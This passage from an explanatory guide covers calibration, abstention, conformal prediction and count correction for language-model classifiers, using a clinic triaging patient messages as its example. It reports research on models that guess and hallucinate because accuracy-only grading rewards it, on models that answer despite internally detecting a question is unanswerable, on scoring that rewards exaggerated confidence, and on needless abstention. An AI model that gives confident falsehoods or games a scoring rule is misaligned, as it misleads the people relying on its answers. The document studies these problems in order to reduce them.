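The forecasts were still of some use for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The AUC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Five of the nine successes came from two groups of linked problems, so that interval is probably too narrow.

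Some of the overconfidence comes from the study's design. A model that picks problems by its own forecasts will pick many whose chances it has overestimated and leave out those it has underestimated. Every problem was also very hard, and the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on hard problems. A gap of 51 points is still enormous, and the model often treated a plausible first step as nearly a full proof. The clinic's nearest equivalent would be to let a model pick the messages it predicts it will classify well, then trust its figures for those messages.

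### What post-training does to confidence

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model. In post-training, developers teach the base model to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Nearly all commercial chatbots are post-trained.

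Base models can be surprisingly well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and used software to group them by meaning. If $B(z)$ is the meaning of answer $z$ and $p(z\mid x)$ is its probability given question $x$, the probability of a meaning $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B(z)=k}p(z\mid x).$$

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the researchers estimated it from the 50 samples. They ran over 650 experiments on trivia, factual and mathematical questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones were about as well calibrated as the large ones.

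Their explanation is that pre-training removes easy mistakes. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. With two possible answers, its average training penalty is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673, so training should find this improvement if it is easy to learn. To make the change, the model must estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. The researchers proved that a model has perfect calibration of this kind exactly when no such improvement remains. The claim that pre-training finds these improvements is partly conjecture, though their experiments support it.

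The theory also predicts that calibration should fail when a model has to work out the answer, because it can't estimate beforehand what the answer will be. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it appeared in far fewer than 100% of the samples.

Post-training is the bigger problem for a clinic. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version also trained on example answers were reasonably well calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better, was much less well calibrated.

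A little arithmetic shows how rewarding correct answers can have this effect. Suppose messages with a certain wording are urgent 70% of the time, and a model earns one point for each right answer. If it answers "urgent" 70% of the time, it earns $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$ points on average. If it always answers "urgent", it earns 0.70. The reward therefore favours giving the same answer every time, so agreement rises to 100% while accuracy can't exceed 70%. (Grading that gives no credit for admitting doubt also rewards guessing, which comes up again with abstention.)

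*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how post-training affects calibration in six pairs of base and post-trained models, using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised average accuracy from 68% to 72%, but it also raised average calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format, which marks what the user wrote and what the model wrote, raised the error further to 0.22.

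They then presented the same answer in two ways, as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 percentage points on average with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with phrases such as "very high". In a check on GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

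This suggests an easy fix. The clinic gets a label from the model, then starts a new conversation, shows it the message, presents the label as the clinic's own, and asks how likely the label is to be right. In the researchers' tests, this reduced calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method.

The study's design may have inflated the size of that improvement. The researchers presented all four options in turn, so three out of four "own" answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The effect also appeared on questions without listed options, so the design doesn't fully explain it. Confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones in either presentation, so a clinic that tries the fix should also check whether it improves the ranking of messages.

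Developers can also reward good calibration directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined a training method with the reward

$$R=z-(c-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The penalty is the model's Brier score for that answer. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, this training lowered the calibration error but didn't improve discrimination. On a harder set of mathematics problems the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

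The cause was that the model's stated confidence varied too little. Before this training, the model and two similar ones gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model based only on what it writes, so a model that almost never writes "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% would be right.

To address this, Wang and colleagues first train the model to express a wider range of confidence levels. They sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solved a question in 20 of 50 attempts, its right answers got a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. They also trained on equal numbers of examples at each target. Across 16 benchmarks, starting with this step improved both calibration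 and discrimination for all five reward methods they tried.

### Whether a model can know where its knowledge ends

For a clinic's purposes, a model "knows" its limits if it is less confident on the questions it will get wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that a language model's confidence could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether their answers would be right. *Calibrated Interpretation* (2022) objects that they generalised about language models from a single pre-trained model in several sizes. Results from Nakkiran and colleagues now support part of Kadavath and colleagues' case for many more base models.

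A model that is well calibrated over a whole set of questions can still fail to recognise individual errors. For example, it could be right on 80% of the questions where it is 80% confident, but wrong every time about rifampicin.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. The researchers tested ten fairly small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without reasoning. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). The researchers then trained a probe, along with small adjustments to the model, to predict the probability the model would give to the right option. On topics kept out of training, the correlation rose to 0.73.

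The first figure comes from stated numbers and the second from the probe, so some of the gain may be due to the change of method. The 0.04 is also consistent with the much better results for reasoning models, which were larger and could work on the question before stating a number.

Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or only consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. With $M$ options and entropy $H$ (the measure of spread used earlier for ensembles), consistency is

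$$1-\frac{H}{\log M}.$$

Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is 88%. A probe that follows consistency will show high confidence in the wrong answer.

Whether confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how similar the questions were to the training data. On the arithmetic test, which closely resembled the arithmetic in training, one model's confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. For another copy of the same model, tested on medical topics left out of its training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On these topics, the model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and its confidence never fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

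The researchers also tested every trained model on all the other sets of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

One explanation is that the model learns two skills. It learns how often it is right on familiar topics. It also learns to detect how strongly it favours an answer, which works on any topic but misses mistakes that the model strongly favours. Yax and colleagues argue that such mistakes may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because it can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one.

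They also argue informally that no finite system can fully describe its own limits, because the description would take up some of the space it has to describe. That may rule out a complete description, but a clinic doesn't need one. A short description such as "unreliable on rarely prescribed drugs" would be enough to send the rifampicin message to a nurse.

The experiment does not show whether larger models, or models that reason first, do better on unfamiliar topics. *Confidence Bench* found, encouragingly, that models mostly stated about 25% confidence on questions about kiosks and other facts that nobody could know from a distance, and were right somewhat more often than that. But the wording of those questions makes it obvious that the model can't know the answer. The message about orange urine contains no such clue, and the model has learned an answer that seems to fit.

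If the model can't detect its own confident mistakes, the clinic needs outside information to correct them. The clinic can include the drug's official leaflet with the message, so that the model has the fact about rifampicin when it answers. It can also label a few dozen messages about each group of drugs and record how often the model was right, which gives staff a record of accuracy that the model doesn't have.

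## Deciding when to give several answers or none

To decide which messages the system should leave to a nurse, staff need to know how often it is right at each level of confidence and how the burden of a referral compares with the harm of a wrong answer.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the rule in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a referral costs $d$. If the system has probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average, so referring is cheaper whenever

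$$1-p>d,\quad\text{or}\quad p<1-d.$$

If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.2, the system should refer every message it has less than an 80% chance of getting right. The 0.2 has to include the nurse's mistakes as well as her time. If she gets 5% of the referred messages wrong, those errors account for 0.05 of it.

The calibration test of 1,000 answers shows how reliable the rule is. When the system stated 60%, 80% and 95% confidence, it was right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, respectively.

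| Policy | Wrong answers | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Refer the 60% row | 140 | 200 | 180 |
| Refer the 60% and 80% rows | 50 | 500 | 150 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |

Referring the lower two rows gives the smallest total loss, which agrees with the rule because their true rates, 50% and 70%, are below the 80% threshold. But a clinic that believed the stated confidence would let the system answer the middle row, where the stated confidence is exactly 80%. Errors in that row would then add 90 to the total loss, compared with 60 for referrals.

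Because misses and false alarms cause different losses at the clinic, a referral is worthwhile only if its loss is less than the expected loss given earlier, $\min(19p,\,1-p)$ false alarms, where $p$ is now the probability that the message is urgent. Suppose having a nurse read a message and choose the label is half as bad as a false alarm. Then the clinic should refer messages with a probability between about 2.6% and 50%, flag those above that range and pass those below it. If a referral is more than 0.95 times as bad as a false alarm, it is never worthwhile.

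### Error against share answered

A classifier that answers only when its confidence is high enough is a selective classifier. Lowering the cut-off raises the share answered and normally raises the error rate too, and a plot of one against the other shows every trade-off the system offers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare this curve with an ideal one, for a system that makes the same mistakes but ranks them all last. If the system is right on a share $a$ of all cases, the ideal accuracy is 100% until it has answered that share, and $a/c$ at any larger share $c$. For the 1,000 answers, $a$ is 76%:

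| Share answered | Accuracy of the answers | Ideal accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 100% | 10 points |
| 80% | 82.5% | 95% | 12.5 points |
| 100% | 76% | 76% | 0 |

Nobody can close the whole gap, because the ideal system puts all its errors last even when the inputs are identical. With the 1,000 messages about a tight chest, for example, only hindsight could separate the 300 urgent ones. Rabanser and Papernot call this part of the gap Bayes noise. They attribute the rest to a model too simple for the problem, confidence that ranks cases in the wrong order, chance variation in a small sample, and a mixture of imperfect training and distribution shift. The sum of these five parts is an upper limit on the gap. The parts overlap, since a larger model often improves both the answers and their ranking.

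Recalibration does little to improve the curve, because it mostly keeps the cases in the same order. With more than two categories, temperature scaling can reorder them slightly. In the Chow example, recalibration saved the clinic 30 only by changing where on the curve the clinic stops. Histogram binning can even make the curve worse, because it gives many cases the same score and leaves the choice among them to chance.

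Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 categories. Temperature scaling improved calibration for three sizes of network but left the gap about the same. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it can change the order of the cases.

Distribution shift widened the gap between actual and ideal accuracy at each share of cases answered. The gap grew as the researchers damaged test pictures more severely, and it was also wider on cancer slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Abstention therefore works worst on unfamiliar cases, which is a problem for anyone who adds it to protect against them.

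### Promising a maximum error rate

A clinic may prefer to cap the error rate, say at 5% of the answers given, and let the system answer as many messages as that allows. Staff have to choose the cut-off using labelled messages and allow for the possibility that a low error rate in a sample is luck. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. So 59 answers without a mistake support the 5% cap with 95% confidence, provided that staff chose the cut-off before checking those answers.

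Trying many cut-offs and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen one did well by chance. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size, and divided the permitted 5% chance of a false promise equally among them. With that correction, a cut-off needs 171 accepted cases with no errors.

The network in the experiment classified 92.9% of small pictures correctly. With 1,000 labelled pictures for choosing the cut-off, a rule based on entropy answered 84.8% of the test pictures and got 2.05% of those wrong. Adding a measure of distance from familiar pictures lowered the share answered to 80.6%. With only 250 labelled pictures, neither rule that used distance could guarantee an error rate under 5%. Gogulapati tested one network on one dataset, with no distribution shift, so distance may be more useful elsewhere. The 2.05% error rate also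 shows that the guarantee made the system decline many pictures it could have answered while staying under 5%.

### Conformal prediction

Some cases call for a shorter list of possibilities instead of a refusal. A prediction set is a list of categories built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, and conformal prediction is the standard way to build one. Suppose the clinic used three categories, emergency, urgent and routine, and wanted the set to contain the true one 90% of the time:

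1. Take 99 labelled messages that nobody used for training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the system assigned to its true category. A high score means that the truth surprised the system.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new message, work out the same score for every category and list those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every category with a probability of at least 15%:

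| Emergency | Urgent | Routine | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 92% | Routine |
| 35% | 55% | 10% | Emergency, urgent |
| 30% | 45% | 25% | All three |

Staff can use the second message as it stands if both categories mean a phone call today. The third should go to a nurse. A set can also be empty when the cut-off is low, and a nurse should read those messages as well.

The method relies on how the new message's score for its true category ranks among the 99 others. If all 100 messages come from the same source, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. For $n$ other messages and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of their scores.

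"Alike in origin" is the assumption of exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 messages would not change the probability of seeing them. The argument requires no other assumption and holds even for a poor model, though a poor model usually produces longer lists. A drug recall or a new branch breaks exchangeability, and then the 90% guarantee no longer holds. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration messages, the true rate for the clinic's own cut-off could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

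### What 90% overall can hide

If the prediction sets contain the true answer for 95% of messages in four fifths of the inbox and 70% in the other fifth, overall coverage is exactly the stated 90%, since $0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.70=0.90$. But patients in that other fifth have a miss rate of 30%, three times the overall rate.

Prediction sets can contain the correct label much less often for rare categories. For example, the useless classifier for the clinic's two labels gives every message a 5% chance of being urgent. About 94 of 99 calibration messages are not urgent and score 0.05, so the 90th smallest score is almost certainly 0.05. Every prediction set then contains only "not urgent". These sets contain the correct label for 95% of all messages, which is more than promised, but for none of the urgent ones.

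In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Barber, Candès and colleagues showed that, without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 90% for each individual message only by producing sets that are nearly worthless. An exact message almost never occurs twice, so calibration data can't rule out that messages identical to the new one behave differently from all the others. To guarantee 90% for every possible data distribution, a method therefore has to include each category at least 90% of the time, whatever the message is about.

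They also considered a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all cases. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99% coverage overall, because even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 10%. They proved that no method can do much better than this without further assumptions.

The partial remedies all require somebody to say which groups matter, so they don't cover a group nobody thought of. The clinic can set a separate cut-off for messages about children, using 99 labelled messages about children. The remedy it needs most is a separate cut-off for each category. It calculates one cut-off from 99 urgent messages and uses it to decide when "urgent" belongs in the set, which then includes "urgent" for 90% of urgent messages. If 5% of messages are urgent, staff must label about 2,000 to find 99 urgent ones. If the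 mix of incoming messages changes, staff can give more weight to calibration messages of the kinds that have become more common, provided they know how much more common each kind has become.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

A language model can write "I don't know" without a cut-off. Whether it does depends on its training, and developers choose training methods partly by test scores.

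Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual scoring rewards models for guessing when they don't know the answer. Some hallucinations, which they define as plausible, confident falsehoods, arise even when the training text contains no errors, because a fact such as an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model that has only been pre-trained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests count "I don't know" as wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 points for guessing and none for abstaining, and any chance of being right gives guessing the higher expected score.

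The first version of the argument, the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

Making wrong answers cost something changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$, answering earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average, which is above zero only when

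$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For a classifier to gain from answering only when it is more than 75% confident, a wrong answer must lose 3 points. The preprint gives the penalty as 2, but its formula yields 3. This scoring rule is Chow's rule on a different scale, and the clinic's referral cost of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 4 points.

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise give no answer. They want mainstream benchmarks to do this, because developers compete on those and can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

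They tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| | Right, alone | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
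| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 7 points and its error rate fell by 30 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models, but would adopt it for all four after subtracting a point for each error.

Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention it and 0.18 when it did. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than always answering "I don't know."

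Kalai and colleagues found that, with the rules stated, the safeguard also slightly raised scores when errors carried no penalty. This result is weaker than it looks because they used a different procedure in that condition, changing the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

### Objections and attempts to train for it

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models give wrong answers by repeating common misconceptions as well as by guessing, and that a grader looking for an exact match may reject a valid answer missing from its key. A penalty for wrong answers can't make a model abstain on a question about orange urine and rifampicin if the model is sure of its mistaken answer. Where the key is wrong, a larger penalty does more harm to models that answered correctly.

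Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that behaves well under stated rules may not do so in ordinary use. Their scheme also treats all errors as equally bad. The clinic writes its own instructions, so it can avoid the first problem by stating the penalty in every request.

The model may not act on the payoffs it is given. *I-CALM* (2026) describes an approach that states such payoffs in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, while other researchers retrain the model. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewarding calibrated confidence made a model's stated confidence much better at separating right from wrong answers on hard mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) says that rewards of this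 kind often build in one fixed level of risk tolerance, and instead trains models to follow whatever target the prompt gives. It notes that an earlier attempt at this did not produce different behaviour for different targets. A clinic can check for that failure in an afternoon by running the same messages with a stated penalty of 1 and then 9, and seeing whether the number of abstentions changes.

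### How often models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on.

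Reasoning models may still be able to detect that a problem is unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that such models had detected this, although they went on to answer. That would fit the argument about grading, since training that rewards only right answers doesn't teach a model to act on such a signal. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies.

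AA-Omniscience has more recent results. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools, and the instructions tell it that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. With $c$ right answers, $i$ wrong ones, $p$ partly right and $a$ abstentions, the score is

$$100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

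A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

They also report a hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, not among the answers it gave. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was 26% and GPT-5's was 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so more than half of its definite answers were false, about the same proportion as GPT-5's.

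Scores have risen a lot since then. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, and most models score lower on it.

The order of the leading models depends on the penalty. The published figures imply roughly these results, ignoring partly right answers for Carbon:

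| | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable gives more correct answers but is also wrong far more often. If staff check every answer anyway, they may prefer Fable, but for unchecked answers Carbon looks much safer. The last column may slightly understate how well both models can do, since either might have abstained more if the instructions had stated a penalty of 3.

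RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), from Ashoka University in India, tested 16 models on diagnosing 200 cases in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct diagnosis earned points according to the stated confidence, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

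Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising cases to hand over. Open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong. The research team said several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often.

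The human lead was larger on the first version, which also used deliberately difficult cases. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported accuracies of 83% for qualified radiologists, 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees.

The results are provisional until the team publishes the full paper it has announced on RadLE 2.0. If the scoring works as The Decoder describes, it has a flaw. At stake $s$, a diagnosis with probability $p$ of being right earns $s(2p-1)$ on average. When $p$ is above 50%, this average rises with $s$, so the best strategy is to claim full confidence whether $p$ is 51% or 99%. A radiologist who honestly reports moderate confidence would therefore score lower on average than one who exaggerates.

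### The cost of needless abstention

A system can avoid every error by never answering, so a low error rate means little without the share of questions answered. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported, 4%. But it didn't reach the top three by score, which implies that it fully answered at most about half of the questions. It may well have been able to answer some of the others.

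The clinic can measure needless abstention by recording the label the system would have given each referred message and comparing it with the nurse's decision. Under the lowest-cost policy in the Chow example, the system would have been right on 310 of the 500 referred messages. Those 310 referrals were unnecessary in hindsight, but nobody could have identified them in advance, and answering all 500 messages would have cost more. The system abstains too often if it refers groups of messages that it would label correctly more than 80% of the time.

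There are few published measurements of this. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models on 50 items. Instructing them to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated their unsupported answers, but also made them abstain on 10% of the answerable items. Fifty items are too few to say much about other models or instructions.

The 0.2 can't stay fixed either. Referring half of the inbox would send nurses 5,000 messages a week, and if they fall behind, an urgent message may wait in the queue longer than it would have with a wrong label. If nurses can read only 2,000, the clinic should refer the messages for which a referral saves most and let the system answer the rest. (Users may also give up on a system that often declines, which comes up again with what to tell them.)

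The burden of abstention can fall unevenly. Suppose the system refers every message below some confidence level, with these results:

| Messages | Number | Right if it answers all | Referred | Right among those it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About adults | 900 | 90% | 150 (17%) | 96% |
| About children | 100 | 68% | 60 (60%) | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 87.8% | 210 (21%) | 93.7% |

Abstention raises overall accuracy by about 6 points. But the system refers most of the messages about children, and its accuracy on those it still answers falls from 68% to 50%, because its mistakes about children tend to be confident. Erik Jones and colleagues reported the same problem in real image and text classifiers in 2021. Abstaining more raised average accuracy but often widened the differences between groups, and it lowered accuracy for some groups.

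Whether a higher referral rate is unfair depends on how soon a nurse reads the referred messages. If she reads them within minutes, the parents whose messages she reads get better service than those who get a label from the software, but if the messages wait until morning, parents wait more often than other patients. The clinic should therefore plot error against the share of messages answered for each group, and record how long referred patients wait. In this example, it should refer all messages about children to the nurses until the system has more of them to learn from, which would add 40 messages to the nurses' 210.

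## Drawing conclusions from many classified items

The clinic's manager may also count the messages marked "urgent" to decide how many nurses to hire, or compare the counts at two branches. Errors in single labels cancel out in these counts only if there are as many misses as false alarms. In a week the system misses 50 urgent messages and raises 475 false alarms, so it flags 9.25% of messages when only 5% are urgent. Using a year of messages would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this overcount.

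Adding up calibrated scores instead of labels avoids the problem. If the 925 flagged messages each score 48.6% and the other 9,075 each score 0.55%, the scores add up to about 500. But this works only if the scores are calibrated on the messages being counted.

### Correcting the count

Staff who know the system's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the share it flags. If $\pi$ is the true share of urgent messages and $p$ is the share flagged, then $p$ consists of the urgent messages caught plus the false alarms:

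$$p=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other systems' output. For the clinic, it gives $(0.0925-0.05)/0.85=0.05$, which is the true 5%.

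The result depends strongly on the error rates that staff enter. If they enter a specificity of 93% instead of 95%, the estimate drops to $0.0225/0.83$, or about 2.7%. The estimate reaches zero at a specificity of 90.75% and is negative below that. If the system labels 380 of 400 non-urgent test messages correctly, the interval for specificity is 92.4% to 96.7%. The share of urgent messages could then be anywhere from 2.0% to 6.9%, even if staff know the sensitivity exactly.

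A weak classifier makes this worse because the correction divides by a small number, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50%, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimate by 20 points.

Rare categories are also hard to count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a case where 0.1% of online content breaks the rules. A classifier that catches 90% of that content and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest will still report nearly twice the true amount. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for pregnancies mentioned in police crash reports. It corrects the count only among reports that a first search picked out, 78% of which were real cases. This keeps the correction stable, but it can't recover cases that the search missed.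 *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the classifier flagged nothing, so there was nothing to correct, and concludes that a rate near zero from a classifier with low sensitivity gives almost no information about the true rate.

The interval around a corrected share has to include the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, after checking it on 164 pairs. The researchers recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, varying the sensitivity, the specificity and the selection of papers each time. They checked specificity on only 94 dissimilar pairs, and the model judged 91 correctly, so the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. They also had to assume that the error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs.

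### False differences between groups

Two branches of the clinic each receive 10,000 messages, and 5% are urgent at both. The system's sensitivity is 90% at both branches, but its specificity is 95% at the first and 90% at the second, perhaps because patients at the second describe minor complaints in more alarming words. The system therefore flags 9.25% of messages at the first branch and 14% at the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 3.9 to 5.6 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But the difference comes from the system's lower specificity at the second branch, not from a larger share of urgent messages there.

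Correcting both counts with the same average error rates makes the comparison worse. With a specificity of 92.5% for both branches, the estimates are 2.1% and 7.9%, so the false difference grows from 4.75 to 5.8 percentage points. Staff need to measure specificity separately at each branch, because correcting each count with its own branch's specificity (95% and 90%) gives 5% for both.

Errors that occur at the same rate in both groups instead make the difference between the groups look smaller. If 5% of messages were urgent at one branch and 10% at the other, with the original error rates at both, the system would flag 9.25% and 13.5%. The real difference of 5 points would appear as 4.25.

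A classifier with high overall accuracy can still produce false differences. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even a language model that is 95% accurate can distort a comparison if its errors are related to what the researcher is comparing. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that the choice between similarly accurate models can also change a study's result.

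### Labelling a random sample by hand

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the classifier's error on the same collection that it is used to count. At the clinic it could work like this:

1. The system labels all 10,000 messages and flags 9.25%.
2. Staff draw 1,000 of them at random and label them by hand.
3. They find 50 urgent messages, of which the system flagged 45. It also flagged 47 that weren't urgent, so it flagged 92 in all and overcounted by 42, or 4.2 percentage points.
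4. They subtract the overcount from the total, which gives $9.25-4.2=5.05\%$.
5. They widen the interval to allow for chance in the sample of 1,000. The margin is about 1.39 points either way.

The interval is 3.7% to 6.4%. Taking the system's labels as true would have given a narrower but wrong interval of 8.7% to 9.8%.

In this case the classifier hasn't helped, because the 1,000 hand labels alone give 5.0% with a margin of 1.35 points. The false alarms add more noise than the extra 9,000 messages remove. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how far to rely on the classifier. If $\bar y$ is the share of the sample that staff labelled urgent, the estimate is

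$$\bar y+\lambda\,(p_{\text{all}}-p_{\text{sample}}),$$

where the two $p$'s are the shares flagged among all messages and in the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.48, which gives 5.02% with a margin of 1.04 points. Staff would have needed about 1,700 hand labels to do as well without the classifier.

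All of this depends on the sample, which staff must draw at random from the messages they want to count. They can't just use the messages that nurses followed up out of worry. As in a calibration test, the sample should not include messages used to train or adjust the system. The hand labels must also be correct, because the method treats any mistake in them as the classifier's.

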